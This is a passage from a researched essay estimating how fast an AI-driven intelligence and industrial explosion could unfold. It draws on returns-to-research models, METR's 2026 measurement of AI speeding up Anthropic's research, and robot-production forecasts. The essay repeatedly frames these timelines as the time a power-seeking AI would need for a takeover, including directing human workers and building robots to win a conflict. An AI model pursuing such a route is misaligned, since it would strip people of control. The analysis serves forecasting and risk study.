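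Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, with an elasticity of exactly 1. Extra researchers always help in this case, but they help less without extra chips. Computing power makes up about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending, so Ho and Whitfill attribute two-thirds of progress to it. The AI workforce then has only a third of its former effect, and their central estimates of *r* fall from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision and from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models. The same cut to the *r* of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues used would make nine doublings take about 23 years instead of 17 months.

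To avoid counting papers, Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI's growth after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. With two-thirds of the weight on computing and one-third on staff, these figures give an *r* of about 0.96, even before the cut for fixed chips.

A bottleneck could also limit the speed of progress but still allow a short burst. Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses such a limit in a rough research note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One standard economic formula caps the speed-up from unlimited AI labour at about 30 times. For instance, the cap is 32 if labour and chips start with equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.83. At 30 times today's pace,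 a year of progress would take 12 days. Progress would soon slow, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while useful research effort had stopped growing. Even so, the first few weeks could bring more change than a government normally handles in a year.

### Data and the work left to people

AI systems also learn from data, and the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. People may struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are at a task. Developers have partly got around this limit in mathematics and programming, where models can learn from their own attempts, much as AlphaZero did at Go.

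AI research suits this method fairly well, since an AI can change a training program, run it and see whether the result is better. Chan and colleagues think the need for data could hold back fields such as biology much more. An AI could become superhuman at improving AI software while remaining an ordinary biologist, which would matter a lot if its route to power depended on new biology.

Work that AI cannot do also limits how fast research can go. If people must do a tenth of the work and nobody can speed them up, research becomes at most ten times as fast, even if AI finishes everything else instantly. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) includes this effect in a general model of research. In its model, the gain from AI depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole process. *The Economics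 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI companies. If a company uses more and more chips to run AI researchers without adding human staff, each extra chip contributes less.

The usual equation hides this problem because it treats research labour as a single quantity. As Tadepalli observes, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power). Each has its own returns to research effort, and whether progress accelerates depends on the lower of the two.

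Fast gains in AI efficiency cannot make up for slow progress in capability, because the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. If AI instead learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, an AI company has to spread the same chips across more work, and its total workforce doesn't grow.

To measure capability, Tadepalli used tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task that an AI completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to more computing power, and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This gives returns for capability of 3.45, well above 1.

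The returns for efficiency are only 1.07, because the amount of work an AI does per unit of computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year while the research workforce has grown almost as quickly, at about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with varying plausible inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, and efficiency had the lower returns in 80%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

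Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The figure also doesn't account for any shortage of chips for experiments or training. If Whitfill and Wu's second result is correct, there might be no explosion in any of the favourable simulations.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's Forethought paper "How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" (2025) starts from the point where AI can do all AI research and estimates how much progress would follow before software approached its limits. They thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of progress at the recent pace would fit into less than one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years would. Their central estimate of *r* is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

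The small difference between their 1.2 and Tadepalli's 1.07 changes the timing a lot. In Chan and colleagues' formula, progress becomes ten times as fast after about two and a half years if *r* is 1.2. If *r* is 1.07, the same acceleration takes about seven years, and the software would have to become twice as good 47 times over, making it more than a hundred trillion times as good as at the start. Software would probably reach its physical limits first. Even a reliable finding that *r* is above 1 would therefore not show that an explosion takes months. Davidson and Houlden get a faster result partly because they allow for an immediate jump in pace when AI takes over the research.

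### How quickly the loop can turn

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and however good the AI researchers are, their successor isn't ready until its training ends. Daniel Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), treat these long runs as one of the two main obstacles to such an explosion, alongside the fixed number of chips.

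Because the equation leaves out this wait, its doublings can keep getting shorter without limit. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so an endless series of them would take only about 19 months. The first nine take 17 months, which leaves about seven weeks for infinitely many more. Nobody expects software to become infinitely good, so the equation must stop being accurate at some point. The shortest forecasts depend on when that happens, because they rely on the steepest part of the curve.

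In practice, AI improves in rounds, whereas the equation treats improvement as continuous, as though every tiny gain immediately helped with the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord proved that ability can grow to infinity in a finite time only if two conditions both hold. The generation time, which is the length of one round, must shrink so quickly that even an endless series of rounds has a finite total length. The gains must also not fade so fast that ability stays below some fixed ceiling.

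An example published in 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that the researchers responsible are AIs running on those computers. After the first doubling, the AIs think twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The one after that takes six months. An infinite number of doublings would therefore take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

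Suppose every round takes three months and makes AI ten times as capable. After four years, or 16 rounds, AI would be ten quadrillion times as capable, which is enormous but finite. The improvement would still be finite if the gain grew from one round to the next. Shortening the rounds doesn't always make it infinite either. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so AI completes only a finite number of rounds by any given date. On Solomonoff's schedule, by contrast, ability would grow to infinity even if every round added the same small amount.

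Generation time, the length of one round of improvement, differs from doubling time, which most forecasts report. A round that takes one month and doubles ability has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it. Doubling times could therefore fall towards zero even if every training run still took three months.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round of self-improvement takes can approach zero. An AI might rewrite its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, within seconds, but the gains from a better scaffold soon run out if the model itself doesn't change. Designing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Ord suggests that progress would speed up while machines replace people in the process, continue at a fast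 but steady percentage rate once the rounds can get no shorter, and level off as software approaches its limits.

However, a minimum generation time may not slow the early part of an explosion much. If improved AI joins Chan and colleagues' workforce only every three months, then by a rough calculation the 512-fold improvement takes a little over two years instead of 17 months. Lowering *r* from 1.39 to 1.2 causes about the same delay. Companies could reduce the delay by improving a model after its main training run, or by using more efficient methods to finish the run sooner. Nobody has good evidence on how much either approach could help.

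Ord doesn't regard the theorem as reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace stayed constant after that, each year would bring a decade of progress. The theorem also implies that an explosion is harder to recognise from early data. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third is faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity if the pattern continues.

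### What software quality leaves out

In most of these calculations, *A* measures efficiency, so when it doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Ord says this is better described as a "labour explosion" than an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a fairly weak OpenAI language model from 2019, would arguably change very little. An intelligence explosion would presumably produce smarter systems as well as more efficient ones, so it might go further than the equation implies. One brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones can, but there is no agreed way to convert greater intelligence into an equivalent number of researchers.

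More computing power wouldn't necessarily give AI every ability. Ord doubts that present methods would succeed at tasks whose answers a computer cannot check, even with unlimited computing power.

All of these models measure the output of AI research, but an AI that wanted power would need other things too. Chan and colleagues think that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up the rest of technology, because scientists would still need time for experiments, manufacturers would need specialised materials, and new products might need official approval. The equation also assumes that the company gains no chips, so after 17 months it is running software 512 times as good on the hardware it started with.

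## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

By late 2026, AI systems were doing enough AI research work for outsiders to start measuring the effect. The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR study its internal records for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October.

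### Inside Anthropic

METR saw data that AI companies normally keep secret. The list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with key staff. Three of the unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz points out that the newer internal models make it hard to believe that a single model, Claude Mythos, brought a one-off jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. One could argue that from the public models alone.

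The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

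Estimates of this kind depend on which model is taken as the start of the faster trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined Anthropic's figures up to Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. If the faster trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, the index's growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a 1.86-fold speed-up. If it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6, the new rate is 67.4 points a year, a 4.28-fold speed-up, because the faster period then consists of little more than one big jump. METR had several later models, so its estimate relies less on a single release.

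METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but regards that number as very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but AI's share has grown since then. Most of AI's contribution came from researchers using it as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that, according to METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw some signs, however, that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

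The index is biased towards tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani, reports METR's worry that progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have sped up as much. This limits what the result can show about takeover, since persuading officials and running a secret project are very messy tasks. METR also says it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has at times grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

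Another possible bias is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. Across the industry, progress wasn't slow during the baseline period. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, near the start of METR's baseline. That speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. A company can evidently double its pace by finding a good new training method, without AI doing much of the research. The 2026 doubling therefore doesn't by itself prove a feedback loop, and the case for one depends on evidence about what caused the doubling.

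That evidence is mostly secret. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of what METR had found most informative. McCandlish said this was because publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would help rivals go faster. The concern is reasonable, but it means the public cannot check the 80% figure. The 1.9 figure is better supported because it comes from test scores and METR could publish it.

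In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. How close the figure is to two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a "dramatic acceleration". In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

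### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, they had given half that figure for Mythos 5. If the whole company had been progressing 12 times as fast, it would have made a year's worth of its former progress every month, but the index shows about two months' worth.

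People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had added 19%. AI coding tools have improved enormously since the early-2025 versions tested, so the trial doesn't show that today's models slow people down. But because the programmers misjudged their own speed, it does give good reason not to rely on a quick poll. METR considered the Slack answers very weak evidence.

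Counting code gives a more objective figure, but it also exaggerates. Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a note from July, METR (2026) converted the eightfold rise into a gain for the whole researcher. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula raises the gain in code to the power of one half:

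8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The researcher becomes only 2.8 times as productive, because reading, planning and judging results have not sped up. If AI mainly speeds up the less important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Even that may be too high, since AI often writes longer programs than a person would for the same purpose, and researchers now ask for code they would not have thought worth writing before.

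Speeding up researchers doesn't speed up progress by the same factor either, because they still need chips for their experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that if every employee really worked four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. If each fourfold gain in working speed multiplied the speed of progress by 1.75, a true twelvefold gain would make progress about 2.7 times as fast, which is within the range METR considers possible.

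The calculation also works backwards. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI is therefore multiplying it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. By Redwood's estimate, that requires employees to work three to four times as fast, which is well below 12 but still a large change in how a research company works.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

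OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a different kind of measurement, the loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are, and the loss is the logarithm of perplexity. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which is like choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. It was 0.91 for GPT-4 and had fallen below 0.8, or about 2.2 tokens, for the latest models.

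Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these results, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the first rate and less than eight months at the second.

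This looks like much stronger evidence of an explosion than Anthropic's doubling, but much of it probably reflects how slowly OpenAI's pretraining had improved before. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's models had become far more capable in the meantime, mainly through training after pretraining, which this measure doesn't capture.

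gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offered an explanation for the acceleration that doesn't depend on help from AI. *gw's Shortform* argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that fixing the problem let it apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the chips it had gathered in the meantime. The timing fits OpenAI's president's description of a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, in a footnote reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

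Some also doubt the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens, and Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Two broader measures of AI ability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. A model that predicts text better may not gain as much from thinking for longer.

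So a sevenfold change in the loss doesn't imply a sevenfold change in the pace of AI research, but it can't be dismissed, because small changes in loss sometimes come with large changes in ability. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. That model began to produce major results in quick succession, which nobody had predicted would happen at that level of loss.

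Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration in a way that depends less on any one company. It fitted several kinds of curve, some straight and some bending upwards, to four measures of AI ability. It then compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting, because a flexible curve can always be made to match the data it is fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

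Epoch AI, however, attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, and its test came too early to include most of the models in METR's study. The test supports the claim that progress has sped up more than once, but provides little evidence about whether AI caused the latest increase. The best evidence on that is still the Anthropic records that METR had access to.

### When acceleration sustains itself

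AI can speed up research without setting off an intelligence explosion. According to METR's *Notes*, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues) models whether the feedback between better AI and faster research could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Without extra staff or chips, that happens only if each improvement adds enough to AI's usefulness to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

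Nobody has shown that Anthropic's doubling met that condition, because AI companies have kept adding chips and staff. The technology writer Ramez Naam has argued that the feedback would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A rough calculation with the figures above gives a similar answer, but only under some generous assumptions.

Suppose that software efficiency used to triple every year, as in Ho and Whitfill's example, and that this pace doubled along with Anthropic's test scores. Software would then have become nine times as efficient in the past year. If β is about 1, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the growing scarcity of ideas would by itself have cut the pace of research to a ninth. To cancel this out, AI would have had to make research nine times as fast, which is a little more than three doublings. It made research only about 1.7 times as fast,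 or about three-quarters of a doubling, so the feedback was around four times too weak.

If AI was already making research 1.2 times as fast in October 2025, it added less during the year, and the feedback was nearly seven times too weak for an explosion. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows more slowly, with a β of 0.4, the feedback was a little under two times too weak. Naam's range is therefore believable for 2026, but it is towards the pessimistic end for anyone expecting an explosion, and a much smaller gap also fits the evidence.

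The weakness of Naam's argument is that the strength of the feedback won't stay the same. Increasing AI's share of the research has a much larger effect when people have little left to do. Suppose AI does its share instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does 40% of the work, research is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Raising that share to 50% makes research twice as fast as without AI, an improvement of only a fifth. But raising it from 90% to 95% increases the speed from 10 times to 20 times.

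A loop that is five times too weak while people lead the research could therefore become strong enough quite suddenly as AI takes over the last of the work. After that, continued acceleration depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, and on having enough chips for experiments. METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of these limits changed several times during the study.

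Even if better software alone can't keep AI progress accelerating, progress may still accelerate for years if companies keep adding chips. A shortage of money or electricity would then slow it, but would not if better software were enough.

### What a doubled pace means for the interval

Doubling the pace of AI research before the first capable system exists mainly makes that system arrive sooner. A company with four years of work left at the old pace would have two. The doubling is not direct evidence of how long a takeover would take afterwards.

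The speedup so far does affect how fast research is moving when the interval begins. If research is already going twice as fast when AI takes over all of it, the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation become eight and a half. The times for every other value of *r* also halve, so the process still takes well over ten times as long with an *r* of 0.7 as with an *r* of 3.2. A measurement of today's pace can't show whether the pace will rise or fall once people are no longer doing the research.

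Even the halving may count the same gain twice, because Chan and colleagues took their starting pace from recent data, which may already include some of AI's help. Anthropic's researchers were still choosing the projects and checking the results in October 2026, so a company that handed all of this work to AI might see a much larger jump on the first day than METR could measure.

The doubling is more useful as evidence about how much warning people would get. AI was already contributing noticeably to research while it still worked mainly as an assistant. Christiano expected this, though Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden threshold did not require it. Yet outsiders learned the size of that contribution only because Anthropic invited them in. Many people who follow the field closely, including METR's own team, had not expected a substantial acceleration. A government relying on public models and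 company announcements would have found out even later.

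## How long factories, robots and laboratories would take

An AI starts with the machines that people have already built, however good its software becomes. If taking over requires robots, new chips or new kinds of weapon, estimates of how long it would take to make them range from a day to thirty years or more.

### Projects that took decades

James Fodor argued in 2022 that the usual takeover stories treat research and manufacturing as though they consisted mainly of thinking. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first designs to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. A chip plant takes years and billions of dollars to build. Engineers on such projects have to obtain unusual materials and precision equipment, test prototypes, and learn from their mistakes on the production line. Fodor concluded that even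 a very capable AI would need years to design and build a "nanofactory", the molecular workshop in Yudkowsky's scenario, and that secrecy would make the job harder.

Fodor makes a similar argument about science. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no obvious increase in the pace of progress. In many fields, progress depends on how much good data researchers can collect. Medical researchers, for example, need years of trials to find out whether a drug works. An AI developing a weapon wouldn't have to protect patients, but it would still need evidence that the weapon worked before relying on it, and simulations can't replace data that hasn't been collected.

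*Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could comfortably rely on robots instead of people for its supplies. The essay notes that Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and that Moderna made its first batch of COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but both companies were building on decades of earlier work. For inventions with little to build on, the essay gives much longer intervals: 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to a mass-produced aeroplane, 36 years from the first synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced mRNA vaccine, and 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb.

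These figures depend heavily on where one starts counting. Nobody was trying to build an atomic bomb in 1905, and the United States dropped the first ones less than seven years after scientists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. The P-80 took 143 days and the F-35 took fifteen years, though both came from the same company under slightly different names. So the essay's intervals are a reasonable guide to how long societies take to use a new idea, but they poorly predict how long a determined, well-funded project would take.

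Its argument about supply chains is better. Even a pencil needs loggers, miners, railways, ships and power stations, and tens of millions of people work in the industries that supply them. An AI that wanted to survive couldn't get rid of people until machines could do all the work that keeps its hardware running. It might still take control earlier, since people might go on mining and driving trains under its direction for decades. The 30-year estimate, even if correct, is the time until an AI could do without people.

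*Contra EY* also quotes an engineer's objection to the claim that an AI could simply hack a factory and make whatever it liked. No factory runs entirely without people. Automated lines make one set of products, and somebody has to physically adjust them before they can make anything else. Production can also be slow even when the equipment already exists. A chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw materials to finished product on a specialised line. An AI might cut that to ten weeks or perhaps one, but it would first have to design and install faster machines. A takeover lasting less than about three months would therefore have to use chips that already existed or were already in production.

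### Whether intelligence can replace experiments

Kokotajlo replied to Fodor that a very capable planner needs fewer trials. Players who race to finish video games are much faster than ordinary good players, even without exploiting bugs, and engineers build a familiar machine faster than a new one because they know what they are doing. An AI far cleverer than any person might begin with a million careful hypotheses consistent with existing data and choose experiments that eliminate as many as possible. It wouldn't have to succeed with every technology, since one powerful technology that needed little testing might be enough. Kokotajlo guessed that getting from human-level AI to swarms of microscopic robots would take between a day and five years, and supposed that Fodor might say three to ten years.

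The comparison with games is imperfect because the fastest players rely on what they and others learned by playing the game thousands of times. Still, the general point is sound, since experts do waste fewer experiments than beginners. Nobody knows how far greater skill could reduce the number of experiments needed.

Suppose a hypothetical project needs 20 rounds of work, each with one week of planning and three weeks of testing, for a total of 80 weeks. An AI that planned instantly but needed just as many rounds would take 60 weeks, saving a quarter of the time. If it also needed only four rounds, it would take 12 weeks. Beyond the time saved by faster thinking, most savings have to come from needing fewer rounds or running tests in parallel.

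One could test Kokotajlo's claim by giving AI systems and teams of human experts the same engineering problem and the same laboratory, then counting the rounds of experiments and the days each needed. The problem should have no published solution and be hard to solve by simulation. If each new generation of AI needed far fewer rounds than the last, that would support Kokotajlo's claim. If better models produced more impressive plans but still needed about as many rounds, that would suggest Fodor is right.

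Most of the available evidence doesn't measure how long factories, robots and laboratories would take. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites a finding that scientists who used AI produced about 30% more papers in 2024 than similar scientists who didn't, with no loss of quality. Much of that gain could come from faster writing. An AI-run laboratory could also do more experiments at once without making any single experiment shorter.

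AlphaFold is more relevant, because it lets biologists predict many protein shapes they would otherwise have to measure. *Contra EY* objected that AlphaFold 2 couldn't handle groups of proteins or the smaller molecules that bind to them, and expected an AI to spend decades managing experiments to fill gaps in knowledge about proteins. By 2024, AlphaFold 3 could predict many of these combinations. But both programs learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, so although they show that an AI can learn a lot from past experiments, they don't show that it can do without them.

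### Robots that people already make

An AI might not need to invent much if it could use existing factories and workers. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, described such a route on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. Better software would come first, and the AI would then operate the cars, robots and other equipment it could control remotely. It could also direct people. Shulman said that even in an advanced factory, employers mostly pay for workers' judgement rather than the movements of their hands, and an AI that understood every part of the process could supply that judgement.

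Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) treats this AI-directed human labour as the first of three stages and estimates that it could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. This stage needs no advance in robotics, but people would have to follow the AI's instructions. They might do so willingly if the AI appeared to be working for its owners.

Shulman suggested that the car industry could make the additional robots. The world makes only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year but more than 60 million cars. During the Second World War, American manufacturers converted civilian plants to military production over several years, without the superhuman management that AI might provide.

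In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd roughly estimates how many robots converted car plants could make. About 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each come to 135 billion kg of machinery. If a robot weighs 80 kg and the converted plants are half as efficient, they could make about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks this might take less than five years. Without the car plants, an industry making 10,000 humanoid robots a year would have to double its output about 17 times to reach a billion. That would take 17 years at one doubling a year, a rate Tesla often managed with cars.

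Weight is a crude way to compare cars with robots. Readers commenting on *How quickly could robots scale up* objected that robots have many more motors and joints per kilogram than cars, and that machines working around the clock would need constant repair. Todd also mentioned an estimate that batteries for a billion robots a year would require ten times the world's current lithium production.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) looks at parts and factories in more detail. It starts with the robots made in 2025.

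| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The trend for humanoid robots is the most striking but the least reliable, because it starts from very few machines and most buyers want them for research or publicity.

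The part in shortest supply is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Even a car plant with plenty of willing workers couldn't make robots without it. Manufacturers make about three million planetary reducers, one of the main types, each year. A typical humanoid uses six, so a year's supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids. Todd's billion would need 2,000 times as many. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think that a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold in a few years.

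Building new factories adds further delay. A Chinese company that is rushing can build one in six to nine months, but most Western companies need two years or more. American carmakers have refitted existing plants in six to ten months. Past industrial growth suggests how fast production might increase after that. In the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter-plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing and took four years to become an industry, even with enormous government spending.

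Denain and Rivière then imagined that robots became good enough for most manual work at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, they think, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year because it doesn't depend on specially built factories.

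These forecasts assume that human managers run the expansion and that robots don't yet help to build more robots, so they are probably too low for an expansion run by a superintelligence. Todd guesses that superintelligence might make the expansion two to ten times as fast as anything in the past. Kokotajlo, commenting on Todd's estimate, guesses that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Starting from 16,000, production would have to double sixteen times, or about once every three weeks. That pace seems possible only if converted plants supplied nearly everything, including billions of reducers that no plant is yet equipped to make.

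### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Once robots can do all the work of making robots, growth is limited by how fast existing factories, mines and power stations can produce new ones, and no longer by a shortage of human workers. Forethought estimates that robot factories needing no human labour, the second stage in its account, could copy themselves about once a year with present technology.

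Damon Binder, of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure by another method. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Steelmakers buy ore and electricity, for example, and machine builders buy steel. Binder added the equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out, then replaced all human labour in the model with robots and computers. If the economy puts all its output into further growth, one mix of industries lets them all expand together at the highest possible rate. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate this rate.

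If an economy grows at a rate of *g* per year, it doubles in about 0.69/*g* years. Allowing for construction delays and poorer ores, Binder found a *g* of 0.59 if plants ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years. If plants never stopped, *g* would be 0.95 and the economy would double in nine months. People would surely consume part of the output, which might lengthen these times to about 2.2 years and 1.2 years.

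A $30,000 robot that does work worth $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. The economy grows much more slowly than this suggests because making another robot also requires machine tools, steel, electricity and buildings, which take much longer to reproduce. The price of robots therefore matters less than one might expect. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would double in a little over two years with plants running at today's hours.

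All this describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and houses and too few machine-tool plants. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates how long the change would take if automation arrived now. Output of machinery and metals would double within months, because there is so little of it to start with. Electricity output would grow much more slowly, because power generation is already large and needs a lot of equipment. With realistic delays and investment, electricity output would take four to five years to double the first time. In one typical case, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* likewise identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

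Scrapping or converting existing buildings and equipment would make electricity output double a few months sooner at most, because people still use most of them and some, such as houses, are of little use for making turbines. Converted car plants could therefore give an AI robots well before it had much more electricity to run industry. This might not delay a takeover, since in Binder's model there are more than 20 million robots at about the time electricity output doubles, and an AI may not need to double a country's electricity supply to win a conflict.

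Some of Binder's assumptions make growth too slow and others make it too fast. He allows no new technology beyond automation, although the AI might be improving technology very quickly. But his model also has a planner who directs investment towards growth from the first day. A reader who recommended Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, thought his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because the tables record what industries need but not whether governments would allow the construction or whether AI could really do every job.

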